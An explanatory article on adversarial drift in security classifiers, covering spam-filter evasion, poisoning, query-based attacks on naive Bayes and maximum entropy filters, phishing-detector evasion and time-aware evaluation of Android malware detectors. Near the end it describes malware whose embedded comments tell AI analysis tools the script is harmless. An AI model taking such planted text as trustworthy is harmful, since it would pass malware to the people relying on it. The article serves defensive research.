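# Adversarial drift: how attackers change what a security classifier encounters, and what retraining can do about it

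## What is adversarial drift?

Adversarial drift is change over time in the inputs to a deployed classifier, caused by an adversary who gains from the classifier's errors. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, which in computer security are usually malicious and benign. Spam filters classify email, malware detectors classify programs and apps, and intrusion detectors classify network traffic or the behaviour of a machine. All three face such adversaries. A spammer whose mail stops arriving will rewrite it, and a filter that caught nearly all of last month's spam may miss most of this month's, even though the filter hasn't changed and the mail is still spam.

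The term "adversarial drift" goes back at least to Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, a workshop paper that also contains malware experiments and design proposals. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) had already observed in *The security of machine learning* that real data sources often change over time, and that an attacker with some control over the data can easily change them further. They considered the analysis of learning under that condition the central problem in machine learning security.

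### How a security classifier works

A learning algorithm builds a classifier by fitting a rule to examples with known labels. The rule then gives each new input a score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as a case study. SpamBayes keeps a score for each token (roughly, each word) that reflects how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the tokens in a new message, compares the result with two thresholds, and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure. The user reads the legitimate and unsure mail and in practice never sees the mail labeled spam.

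To keep the classifier current, somebody collects recent inputs and finds their true labels, either by inspecting them or, as Barreno and colleagues suggest, by watching what they do to a test machine. The learning algorithm runs again with the new examples included, and the new classifier replaces the old one. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of periodic retraining as typical in spam filtering, network intrusion detection and virus detection. The loop of scoring, acting, labeling and retraining has no natural end. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, describes a permanent arms race between attackers and the people who maintain these systems.

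Labelling is the slow and expensive step, and defenders commonly reduce it in two ways. In active learning, they select a limited number of new inputs for humans to label, often those the current model is least certain about, and retrain on them. In self-training, they retrain on labels predicted by the model itself, without human review.

### What a test score measures

Before deployment, an engineer usually tests a classifier by training it on some of the labelled examples and counting its mistakes on the rest. The false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier misses. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious, and flags 90 of the malicious messages and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its false negative rate is 10 per cent and its false positive rate is only 1 per cent,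 but more than half of its 189 alarms are false. Biggio argues in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that where malicious events are very rare, even an extremely low false positive rate is typically unacceptable.

The F1 score folds both kinds of mistake into one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious (here 90 out of 189, or 48 per cent), and recall, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags (90 per cent). Written in counts:

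F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the filter above that gives 180/289, or about 0.62.

All of these figures are averages over one collection of inputs. Using them to predict next month's performance requires assuming that the training data and the data the classifier meets in use come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Engineers need to assume something like this because they can't test on next month's inputs. But a careless experiment can hide the assumption's failure. If an engineer splits several years of malware at random into training and test sets, the classifier trains on some samples that are newer than those it is tested on. The results can then be accurate for that collection but a poor guide to performance on future malware. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of experimental bias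 in malware classification, treats this use of newer samples in training as a widespread source of skewed results.

### The formal definition

Kantchelian and colleagues model time explicitly. *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, Baqazi's lecture slides on their paper, gives the notation. Let x be an instance, such as one email or one program. The encounter distribution X_t gives the probability X_t(x) that the deployed classifier encounters x at time t. The true labelling c gives each instance its correct label, c(x). Retraining produces a sequence of models, H_t, and the defender wants H_t(x) = c(x). Population drift means only that X_t ≠ X_t′ for two different times t and t′.

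It matters that c has no subscript. In this formalism the correct answers stay put, while the inputs and the models move. The error rate at time t follows directly:

error at t = the sum of X_t(x) over every x for which H_t(x) ≠ c(x)

With c fixed, the error rate can rise because the model gets worse or because X_t moves weight onto instances the model already got wrong. Any realistic model has such instances. A blind spot is a set of malicious instances that the current model labels benign. If nobody sends these instances, the blind spot neither harms the defender nor affects the measured false negative rate, since it contributes to the sum only in proportion to how often they arrive.

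Adversarial drift is population drift that an adversary causes deliberately. In the definition Baqazi reports, the adversary makes changes either to get past the classifier immediately or to make it easier to get past later. Barreno and colleagues describe a "red herring" attack that has the second aim. Its target is Polygraph, a system that learned signatures for viruses that keep changing form. The attacker puts a useless feature in all the malicious samples that the defender will collect for training. The defender catches these samples, as the attacker intends, and training on them produces a signature that requires the useless feature. The attacker then leaves the feature out of the next wave, which gets past the detector.

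Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, credit Kantchelian and colleagues with another example, data nullification. An adversary who has learned too much about the training data imitates benign inputs so closely that the features in use no longer separate the two classes. The attacker gains more than a single evasion, because retraining on those features cannot separate the classes again. People have to examine samples by hand and devise new features.

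### Evasion and poisoning

The two halves of the definition roughly match an older distinction. Barreno and colleagues call an attack exploratory if it exploits a classifier's mistakes without affecting its training, and causative if the attacker influences the training data. These are now more commonly called evasion and poisoning attacks. The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues has two other axes. One separates integrity attacks, which aim at false negatives, from availability attacks, which aim at false positives, as when an unscrupulous merchant wants a defence system to block a competitor's customers. The other runs from attacks targeted at a particular instance to indiscriminate ones. With two options on each axis, there are eight classes of attack. Huang and colleagues later added attacks on privacy, where the adversary uses the classifier's responses to extract confidential information.

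Barreno and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, so a filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the defender retrains the filter with the harmless messages labeled as legitimate, the new filter will tend to pass the pitch. The trick works only if the retraining happens before the campaign starts, and it is harder with a pitch full of words that strongly indicate spam.

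They also describe evasion as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses a procedure for producing inputs. The algorithm then trains a classifier on data from a distribution that the attacker does not control. After that, the attacker's procedure uses whatever the attacker knows about the classifier to determine the distribution of inputs it will face. A competent attacker concentrates probability on the inputs that harm the defender most. In the poisoning version, the attacker also influences the training distribution. In the notation above, one round of the evasion game is a step from X_t to X_t+1, taken by an attacker who knows something about H_t. Barreno and colleagues mention that the game can repeat. Adversarial drift is the change in the input stream over these repeated rounds.

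Repetition also makes it harder to distinguish evasion from poisoning. A message that a spammer rewords to evade H_t may become a training example for H_t+1. It helps the defender if a human labels it correctly, but acts as poison if self-training labels it benign, even if the spammer didn't intend that. The taxonomy sorts attacks by their influence over training, and in a system that retrains on its own traffic, nearly everyone who can send an input has a little influence. Not all poisoning involves drift, since an intruder who breaks into the defender's archive and flips stored labels will change the next model without changing X_t.

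### Other kinds of change

Statisticians classify changes in data by which part of the distribution changes, and Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, applies their categories to security. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, for instance when programs begin to call certain operating-system functions more often. Label shift is a change in the base rate of a class, such as a rise in the share of apps that are malicious. Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input should now get a different label. Pendlebury notes that security researchers commonly use "concept drift" for all three, because in practice it is extremely difficult to tell how much of the error each one causes.

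The list sorts changes by what changes, while "adversarial" describes who caused the change and why, so adversarial drift is not a fourth item on the list. Pendlebury places the work of Kantchelian and colleagues under covariate shift, which seems right if c is fixed. But a spammer who sends twice as much of the same mail causes label shift. Twice as many messages get through, though the false negative rate stays the same and the spammer has not designed anything to evade the filter.

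A malware detector classifies a program using a list of features extracted from it, and the list always leaves something out. Suppose that malware authors find a way to do harm through a system function that the list omits. A harmful app and a harmless one can then have identical features. As the harmful apps multiply, the best guess for that set of features flips from benign to malicious, although no individual app has changed its true label. This is covariate shift if the instances are programs, but a change in the labelling if they are feature lists. The defender's problem is harder than it would seem from c being fixed, because no rule over the existing features can classify both apps correctly. By contrast, c itself changes when, for example, an app store decides that a kind of advertising software it used to tolerate is now malicious.

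An adversarial example is an input that somebody has crafted so that a given model gets it wrong. It becomes drift when people start sending it, because only then does it change what a deployed classifier encounters. Standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed, and Goodfellow (2019) points out that most research on adversarial inputs has concerned attackers who break the "identical" assumption. An attacker who finds one input that works and sends it a thousand times also breaks the independence assumption. According to Pendlebury, each successful attack causes a sudden drop in performance, and over months these drops add up to the steady decline that defenders call drift.

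Researchers have mostly studied drift and adversarial attacks separately. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) note this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* and then attack a detector designed to cope with drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes experiments that combine the two, using adversarial examples against Android app classifiers whose training and test data come from either the same year or different years.

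Ordinary drift happens without an adversary. Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish adversarial drift from it by three features: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and the change aims to subvert that classifier, so it counts as adversarial drift only if performance drops. The second feature is the most valuable because it implies that the defender has some influence over the direction of the drift through the choice of model.

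The first and third marks are too strict for the definition of Kantchelian and colleagues. The first would exclude the watch seller's preparatory messages because they are benign, and the third would exclude the red herring samples because they cause no drop in performance when they arrive. Yet both are clearly attempts to make later evasion easier. It is better to keep only the second mark and use it to test whether the change would have happened if the defender had been running a different classifier.

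### Three cases

Retailers send far more promotional mail during the December holiday season than in October, so the encounter distribution shifts, and a filter trained in October may start to flag genuine offers. This is ordinary drift, because the retailers would have sent the same mail whatever filter was running. If spammers send more fake delivery notices in December because people are expecting parcels, that is also ordinary drift. The senders are malicious and the change is deliberate, but they are adapting to the recipients, not to the filter. It is adversarial drift if they choose delivery notices because they have noticed that the filter lets more fake ones through when real ones are common.

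A new malware family is a harder case. Suppose a programmer writes one from scratch, with new code and a new way of making money, without considering detectors. The classifier may well fail to detect it, and the false negative rate may jump. Under the definition, this is still ordinary drift, because nobody designed the change to evade detection. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) treats each family as a separate population and examines whether its features change over time, which helps to distinguish new families from changes to old ones. Work led by Chow (2023) examines how individual families contribute to a classifier's performance under drift.

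Drift that starts innocently can soon become adversarial. Suppose ten such families appear, a detector stops eight, and the criminals who distribute malware put their money into the two that get through. The mix of malware in circulation then moves towards the detector's blind spot, even though the programmers still haven't thought about detectors. With a different detector, the distributors would have chosen a different pair, so this is adversarial drift by the test, and it seems reasonable to say that the distributors designed it. The two stages look much alike to the defender, because the encounter distribution contains no information about anyone's intentions. Pendlebury holds that drift in security data is largely the work of adversaries. This may be true, but it is a claim about how much of the drift adversaries cause, which can't be determined from the definition alone.

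A spammer who rewords mail after it is blocked is a clear example of adversarial drift. Barreno and colleagues call this character the shifty spammer, who swaps familiar spam words for less common synonyms until the message gets through. The spammer needs a way to find out which versions arrive, and can reword only so much, because a garbled advertisement sells less. Suppose that one message in ten is this spammer's advertisement in wording A, which the filter always blocks, and the rest is benign mail, which the filter always passes. The spammer then switches entirely to wording B, which the filter also always passes. In the notation, X_t(A) falls from 0.1 to 0 and X_t(B) rises from 0 to 0.1, while c still labels both wordings malicious and the model has not changed. The false negative rate rises from zero to 100 per cent. The false positive rate stays at zero because it depends only on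 benign mail, and the filter would still get a perfect score on a held-out test of last month's messages.

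## How can an adversary who controls only some of the inputs defeat a well-tested classifier?

The spammer who switched to wording B sent only one message in ten, but the switch raised the filter's false negative rate from zero to 100 per cent, because that rate is an average over malicious inputs only and the spammer wrote all of them.

### The input stream as a mixture

The encounter distribution has a benign part and a malicious part:

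X_t = (1 − p)B + pA_t

Here B is the distribution of benign traffic, A_t is the distribution of attacks at time t, and p is the share of all inputs that are attacks. For simplicity, we assume that B stays constant and that everything drawn from A_t is malicious, which excludes the harmless messages a poisoner sends in preparation. The adversary chooses A_t and partly controls p, since sending more attacks raises p, but p also depends on the amount of benign traffic.

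Let S be the model's entire blind spot. Attacks that land in S make up p × A_t(S) of the stream, and attacks of every kind make up p of it, so

false negative rate at t = pA_t(S) / p = A_t(S)

The false negative rate is calculated only over malicious inputs, so a sole attacker who sends one input in ten thousand has as much power over it as one who sends half the stream. With many attackers, the distribution of malicious inputs, A_t, is a blend of their choices, and each controls only part of it. The false positive rate depends on the model and the distribution of benign inputs, B, so the adversary can't change it while both stay the same.

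Suppose a model missed 1 per cent of last month's attacks in a careful test. Over the next few weeks, the attackers change what they send until 60 per cent of their attacks are of the kind the model misses. The miss rate is then 60 per cent, even though neither the model's label nor the true label has changed for any input.

A larger test would not have helped. With 100,000 of last month's attacks in the test set, the margin of error on that 1 per cent would be about 0.06 percentage points. But the test would still estimate A_t(S) for last month's A_t, which is how often last month's attackers happened to land in the blind spot. It would not measure how many instances the blind spot contains or how easily an attacker can reach them.

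### What volume does

Volume affects nearly everything else the defender looks at. The table below uses invented numbers for a day when the model receives 99,000 benign inputs and wrongly flags 99 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| | Before the move | After the move | After the move, plus 9,000 crude attacks | After the move, at a tenth of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
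| Attacks missed | 10 | 600 | 600 | 60 |
| Total alarms | 1,089 | 499 | 9,499 | 139 |
| False negative rate | 1% | 60% | 6% | 60% |
| Precision | 91% | 80% | 99% | 29% |
| Share of all inputs misclassified | 0.11% | 0.70% | 0.64% | 0.16% |

The last row stays below 1 per cent throughout, so an engineer who watches overall accuracy will hardly notice the move. The number of alarms falls by more than half, which a manager could easily mistake for good news.

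In the third column, the attackers send the same 600 successful attacks plus 9,000 obvious ones, all of which the model catches. The false negative rate drops to 6 per cent and precision is nearly perfect, but those 600 attacks still get through, and analysts have about nineteen times as many alarms to work through as they would without the obvious attacks. In the last column, the attackers send fewer attacks instead. False alarms don't fall with the number of attacks, so seven alarms in ten are false, and analysts who keep finding nothing may check less carefully.

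An adversary who controls only some of the inputs can defeat a well-tested classifier by making the mix of inputs differ from the mix in the test. A detector that does well on a balanced test can be useless in practice for the same reason. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Google's large language model Gemini 3 Pro reports of how 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs behaved in an isolated test environment. The model recognised 96.2 per cent of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8 per cent of the benign programs, a false positive rate that Saul and colleagues judged too high for practical use. If it received 99,000 benign and 1,000 malicious programs a day, the model would raise 8,712 false alarms alongside 962 true ones.

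### What a disguise costs

The formula allows A_t(S) to reach 100 per cent, but attackers face practical limits. A spam message must still sell something, and a phishing page must still look like the bank's. Every change takes effort, and some make the attack less effective. Attackers also know only partly where the blind spot lies.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) builds the first two of these limits into a model. It treats classification as a game in which the adversary can alter malicious inputs but not benign ones. Altering a feature has a cost, and getting a malicious input labelled benign has a value. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the input labelled benign, and makes them only if they cost less than that value. The model uses the same mixture of benign and malicious distributions as above, and the adversary changes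 only the malicious one.

The classifier in their experiments is naive Bayes, at the time the standard method for spam filtering. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights up as if words occurred independently:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

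The filter labels a message spam if the total of its word weights exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message is 2.5 above the threshold, and the spammer can add "syntax", with a weight of −1.8, and "seminar", with a weight of −1.0, at a cost of 1 each. Neither word is enough alone, but together they bring the message 0.3 below the threshold for a cost of 2. If delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds both. Disguising a more blatant message that needs 25 such words would cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer doesn't disguise it and the filter still blocks it.

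Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer scored 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages without an adversary, and all 481 when the spammer could add words. In the notation above, A_t(S) rose from 0.20 to 1, while B, p and the model stayed the same.

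In another version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, also at a cost of 1 each. Naive Bayes then missed 408 spam messages and caught 73. This suggests that a defender gets little protection when an attacker has to preserve a message's meaning, and the synonym rule is stricter than any constraint on a real spammer.

The paper's main proposal is a classifier that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a cost-minimising spammer would have turned into that message, and uses the sum of their probabilities as the probability that a spammer would send it. Against added words, this classifier missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed with no adversary, and its false positives fell from two to none. Against synonyms, it missed 164 spam messages.

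The false positives fell because the adversary-aware classifier is built on the assumption that a spammer who can easily disguise a message will do so. Under that assumption, a message that looks like ordinary spam probably comes from somebody innocent. Taken literally, the formula gives such a message no chance of being spam, so a spammer who sent last year's advertisement unaltered would get through. The classifier's low miss count therefore holds only against the kind of spammer it was designed for.

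Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding task, and the classifier's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the next model no longer counted them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they worked as disguises again.

These results all assume that each side knows the other's costs and values, and that the first-round spammer also knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic, and in two papers they measured how well a spammer can do without that knowledge.

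### How much an attacker needs to know

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both had a false positive rate of 10 per cent, which is high partly because users mislabelled some messages. The spammer's only tactic was to add words typical of legitimate mail.

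The first spammers in the study had no access to the filter, so they had to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made their messages more likely to be blocked, because so many real spammers had already used random words as padding that the filters treated unusual words as a sign of spam. Common English words worked, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Choosing words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in publicly archived spam reduced that number to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy, when word frequencies came from the English text that worked best against each filter.

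Other spammers could send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrived. They started with one spam message and one legitimate message and changed one into the other a word at a time, until changing a single word changed the label. That gave them a message that the filter barely classified as spam. They then added dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that got the message through was a good word. A longer procedure found the best words.

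| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter did better than naive Bayes on the usual test, with 31 per cent fewer false negatives at the same false positive rate. Yet adding nine well-chosen words got half of its blocked spam through. It relies more heavily than naive Bayes on a few features with very large weights. Its most legitimate-looking feature could move a typical blocked message 63 per cent of the way to the threshold, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that discourages large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but it was still easier to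 attack than naive Bayes.

Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 of them reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. They doubted that a defender could stop the probing by making the filter's decisions slightly random, since the spammer can send each test message several times and average the results.

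After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on data that included correctly labeled disguised spam, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the spam contained added words. But the spammer in this experiment did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new word lists.

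Lowd and Meek's other paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), addresses the same question in a general form. It assumes an attacker who has an ideal input, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and a penalty for every departure from it. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects, and can request the label of any other. The goal is to find the accepted input with the lowest penalty, or close to the lowest, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the number of features.

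An attacker can find an input that a linear classifier accepts at close to the minimum cost. Linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. If they are yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, and every change costs the same, the attacker can always find an accepted input that costs at most twice the minimum.

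For yes-or-no features, the attacker starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one. The attacker undoes any unnecessary differences, then tries to replace two differences with a single new one, and stops when neither step works anymore. The result has at most twice as many differences as the best possible message. If it had more, some change in the best message would help the attacker more than the two weakest changes in the current one combined, so the attacker could still swap those two for it.

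The attacker never learns the whole classifier this way. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given yes-or-no feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is always fast. Evasion is much easier than reconstruction because the attacker needs to find only one suitable input that the classifier mislabels. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) studies the same problem of near-optimal evasion for a wider group of classifiers, in which one of the two classes forms a convex region.

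On the Hotmail filters, the attacker's message typically required 10 to 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum, and at worst 50 per cent more. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only the thousand most common words, the medians fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy in which the attack could not begin because the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's label. A real spammer would have tried again with a different pair of messages.

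### Other ways to find a blind spot

Testing against the real target is slow and may attract attention. Malware authors can instead use public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which runs a submitted file through many detectors and returns their verdicts. According to earlier research that Saul and colleagues cite, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to such services and revise the code until no detector flags it. The target's own detector may not be among those on the service, but a file that gets past dozens of products has a good chance of evading the target's too. The practice carries some risk because researchers use the same services. Saul and colleagues, for example, took behaviour reports for about 90,000 files from VirusTotal.

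An attacker can also practise on a surrogate, a model built to behave like the defender's and trained on public data or on the outputs of the defender's classifier. The spammers who guessed words from public text were in effect using a crude surrogate, because the ratio of a word's frequency in ordinary English to its frequency in spam is close to the weight naive Bayes would calculate. This worked less well against a different kind of model. Reuters news articles were the best source of words against naive Bayes but the worst against a maximum entropy classifier, where the spammer needed 735 words, compared with 112 against naive Bayes.

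*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage attack that needs no surrogate model. The attacker first sends varied probes and notes which ones the system accepts, then generates many inputs similar to those. Sethi and colleagues point out that such attacks are hard to prevent because the attacker uses only the access any ordinary user has.

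All of these attackers are trying to learn something about a model. But attacks can drift into the blind spot without anyone trying to learn about the model, as long as the people who send them repeat what worked and drop what didn't. The malware distributors did this when they put their money into the two families that a detector missed.

Suppose that 1 per cent of attack campaigns lie in the filter's blind spot, and that in every round the senders double the campaigns that got through and halve those that were blocked. The ratio of successful to blocked campaigns starts at 1 to 99 and grows fourfold each round. The share in the blind spot therefore rises from 1 per cent to 4, 14, 39 and then 72 per cent, passing the 60 per cent of the earlier example in the fourth round. If the senders began with 1,000 campaigns, they now send only about 220, but 160 of those get through instead of 10.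 The senders can do all this without probing the filter or knowing that it uses machine learning.

If the senders keep blocked campaigns at their old volume, the same change takes eight rounds. If none of the original campaigns had been in the blind spot, repeating the successes would not have helped, and the senders would have had to wait until somebody tried a new variation, perhaps by accident. Variety among attackers is therefore dangerous to the defender even when no individual attacker is clever. The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same for all four rounds and that the senders can tell which campaigns succeeded. A spammer can tell by counting sales, and a password thief by checking whether any passwords came in.

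### What attackers do in practice

Most research on evasion assumes a more skilled and patient attacker than this one. In the usual academic attack, the attacker calculates the model's gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and uses it to choose which changes to make. Apruzzese, Anderson and other researchers from universities and security companies argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers rarely do this.

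Their best evidence comes from a commercial detector that examines images of web pages to find phishing pages, which imitate a known company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as too uncertain to classify without a human. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of these, until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. In 25 the attackers changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they blurred the logo, and in 20 they cropped part of the image. Some pages left out the logo or the name, and six had neither. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

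The other 4,500 pages had confused the detector because they were unlike its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. Only about one uncertain page in 46 showed signs of evasion, so a detector's error isn't necessarily the result of an attempt to evade it. The share of evasion among all the detector's mistakes could be different, because the sample contains only pages on which the detector was unsure. Analysts would never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently labelled benign, and the most successful attacks would be among those pages. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't prove how anyone made a given page, though an attacker can blur a logo without computing a gradient.

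A page with no logo and no company name must be less convincing to its victims, so attackers who use these tricks are evidently willing to fool fewer people in order to get past the classifier.

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The teams could see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned, which is more information than a real attacker usually gets. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winning team used 320 queries, and the other three used 343, 608 and 9,982.

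Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners were the most efficient. But the winning team was two specialists who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team's thousands of queries were automated and probably took little human effort. The winners had waited to see how others were doing, so 42 days overstates their work. Still, the contest suggests that a criminal with cheap queries and expensive staff would copy the fourth team. The tens of thousands of test messages in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments may therefore be less of an obstacle than they seem.

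Queries are harder to use against a large platform. In a case study of Facebook's defences against spam, Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers. The first three look, in order, for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and only the last examines the content of a post. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer was responsible. The platform may also vary its response to the same post, by removing it, banning the account, asking for proof that the user is human, or waiting. An attacker who sends thousands of probes in a short time risks detection by the first layer. These defences make the content classifier's blind spot much harder to map, but a sender who merely repeats successful campaigns doesn't need to know which layer stopped the others.

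Economics also affect how long an attacker can exploit one weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious trait in common, not finding an adversarial example. If every attack uses the same trick, the defender can block them all with one rule after noticing it.

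Academic research provides limited evidence of how common the various methods are. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 per cent reported experiments on images, and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

A newer target is the language model that some defenders use to read suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The group found 84 samples from four malware families that contained text addressed to an AI system. The earliest, a short script called FRUITSHELL that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, begins with a comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless and only generates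 prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so it can matter only if a language model reads the file and mistakes the comment for a trustworthy description or an instruction.

This disguise takes almost no effort, since the attacker adds only two lines and the malware works as before. The benefit is uncertain, because even the best techniques turned the analysis in the attacker's favour in only about 35 per cent of Talos's test runs. But a spammer in the 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues would still make such a change, because in that model a change that takes no effort is worth making if it has any chance of success and doesn't make detection more likely.

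That last condition may not hold. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to work, so a defender can search for it, and a sentence assuring an AI system that a file is safe is a strong reason to suspect the file. An attacker who adds one to fool a language model may enable a simple keyword scanner to catch a file it would otherwise have missed.

Attackers have copied the trick anyway. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found its comment word for word in nine scripts that weren't versions of FRUITSHELL, from at least four actors. The copiers seem not to have adapted the comment to any particular detector, and it is unknown whether they kept it because it worked. Copying it takes so little effort that it would probably spread even if it rarely succeeded. Talos found the samples by searching for such text, so its count doesn't measure how common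 the practice is among malware in general.

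## How quickly do detectors decay, and how much of the decay is the adversary's doing?

An Android malware detector that scores an F1 of 0.91 on a random train-test split may average only 0.58 over the two years after its training data ends. Without retraining, detectors often decay about this fast. It is harder to establish how much of the decay attackers cause, because nearly all the measurements come from models that researchers trained on archived malware and never deployed.

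### How a random test leaks the future

The usual way to test a classifier is k-fold cross-validation. With k = 10, an engineer shuffles the labelled examples, divides them into ten equal parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. The average score is a fair estimate of future performance only if the stationarity assumption holds.

Malware comes in families whose members share code, and new families keep appearing. Suppose a family first appears in June 2016 and the collection contains 200 of its variants. In each round, about 180 of them are in the training data and 20 in the test set, so the classifier only has to recognise near copies of correctly labelled programs it was trained on. A detector in use in June 2016 would have had to classify the first variant without training on any of the others.

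Baqazi describes two experiments by Kantchelian and colleagues. They used executable malware with known dates of appearance, split at mid-April into two periods of 60,000 malicious samples each. They trained linear support vector machines, which are linear classifiers whose weights leave the widest gap between the classes, and kept the false positive rate below 1 per cent. One experiment compared time-ordered with random splits, and they concluded that security evaluations should avoid random cross-validation. In the other, they always tested on the most recent samples and examined the effect of ignoring temporal order in training. They again concluded that accuracy figures must account for drift and temporal order.

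*TESSERACT*, which first appeared in 2018, turned this advice into rules for experiments. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, the malicious and benign examples must come from the same stretch of time. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use.

Without the rule about matching periods, a researcher could easily take malware from one archive and benign apps from a newer one. The classifier could then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they call functions that Android added recently, and do well in the test without learning to recognize malware.

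The researchers applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a linear support vector machine that uses features such as an app's permissions and the network addresses in its code, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. The table gives the two detectors' F1 scores with 10 per cent malware in both the training and the test data.

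| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test set includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decay completely. With 90 per cent malware in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. A program that labelled every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test.

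### Measuring decay with one number

A detector's score changes from month to month, which makes it awkward to compare two detectors. *TESSERACT* therefore introduced the area under time, or AUT, which summarises the whole curve:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(x_k) + f(x_k+1)] / 2

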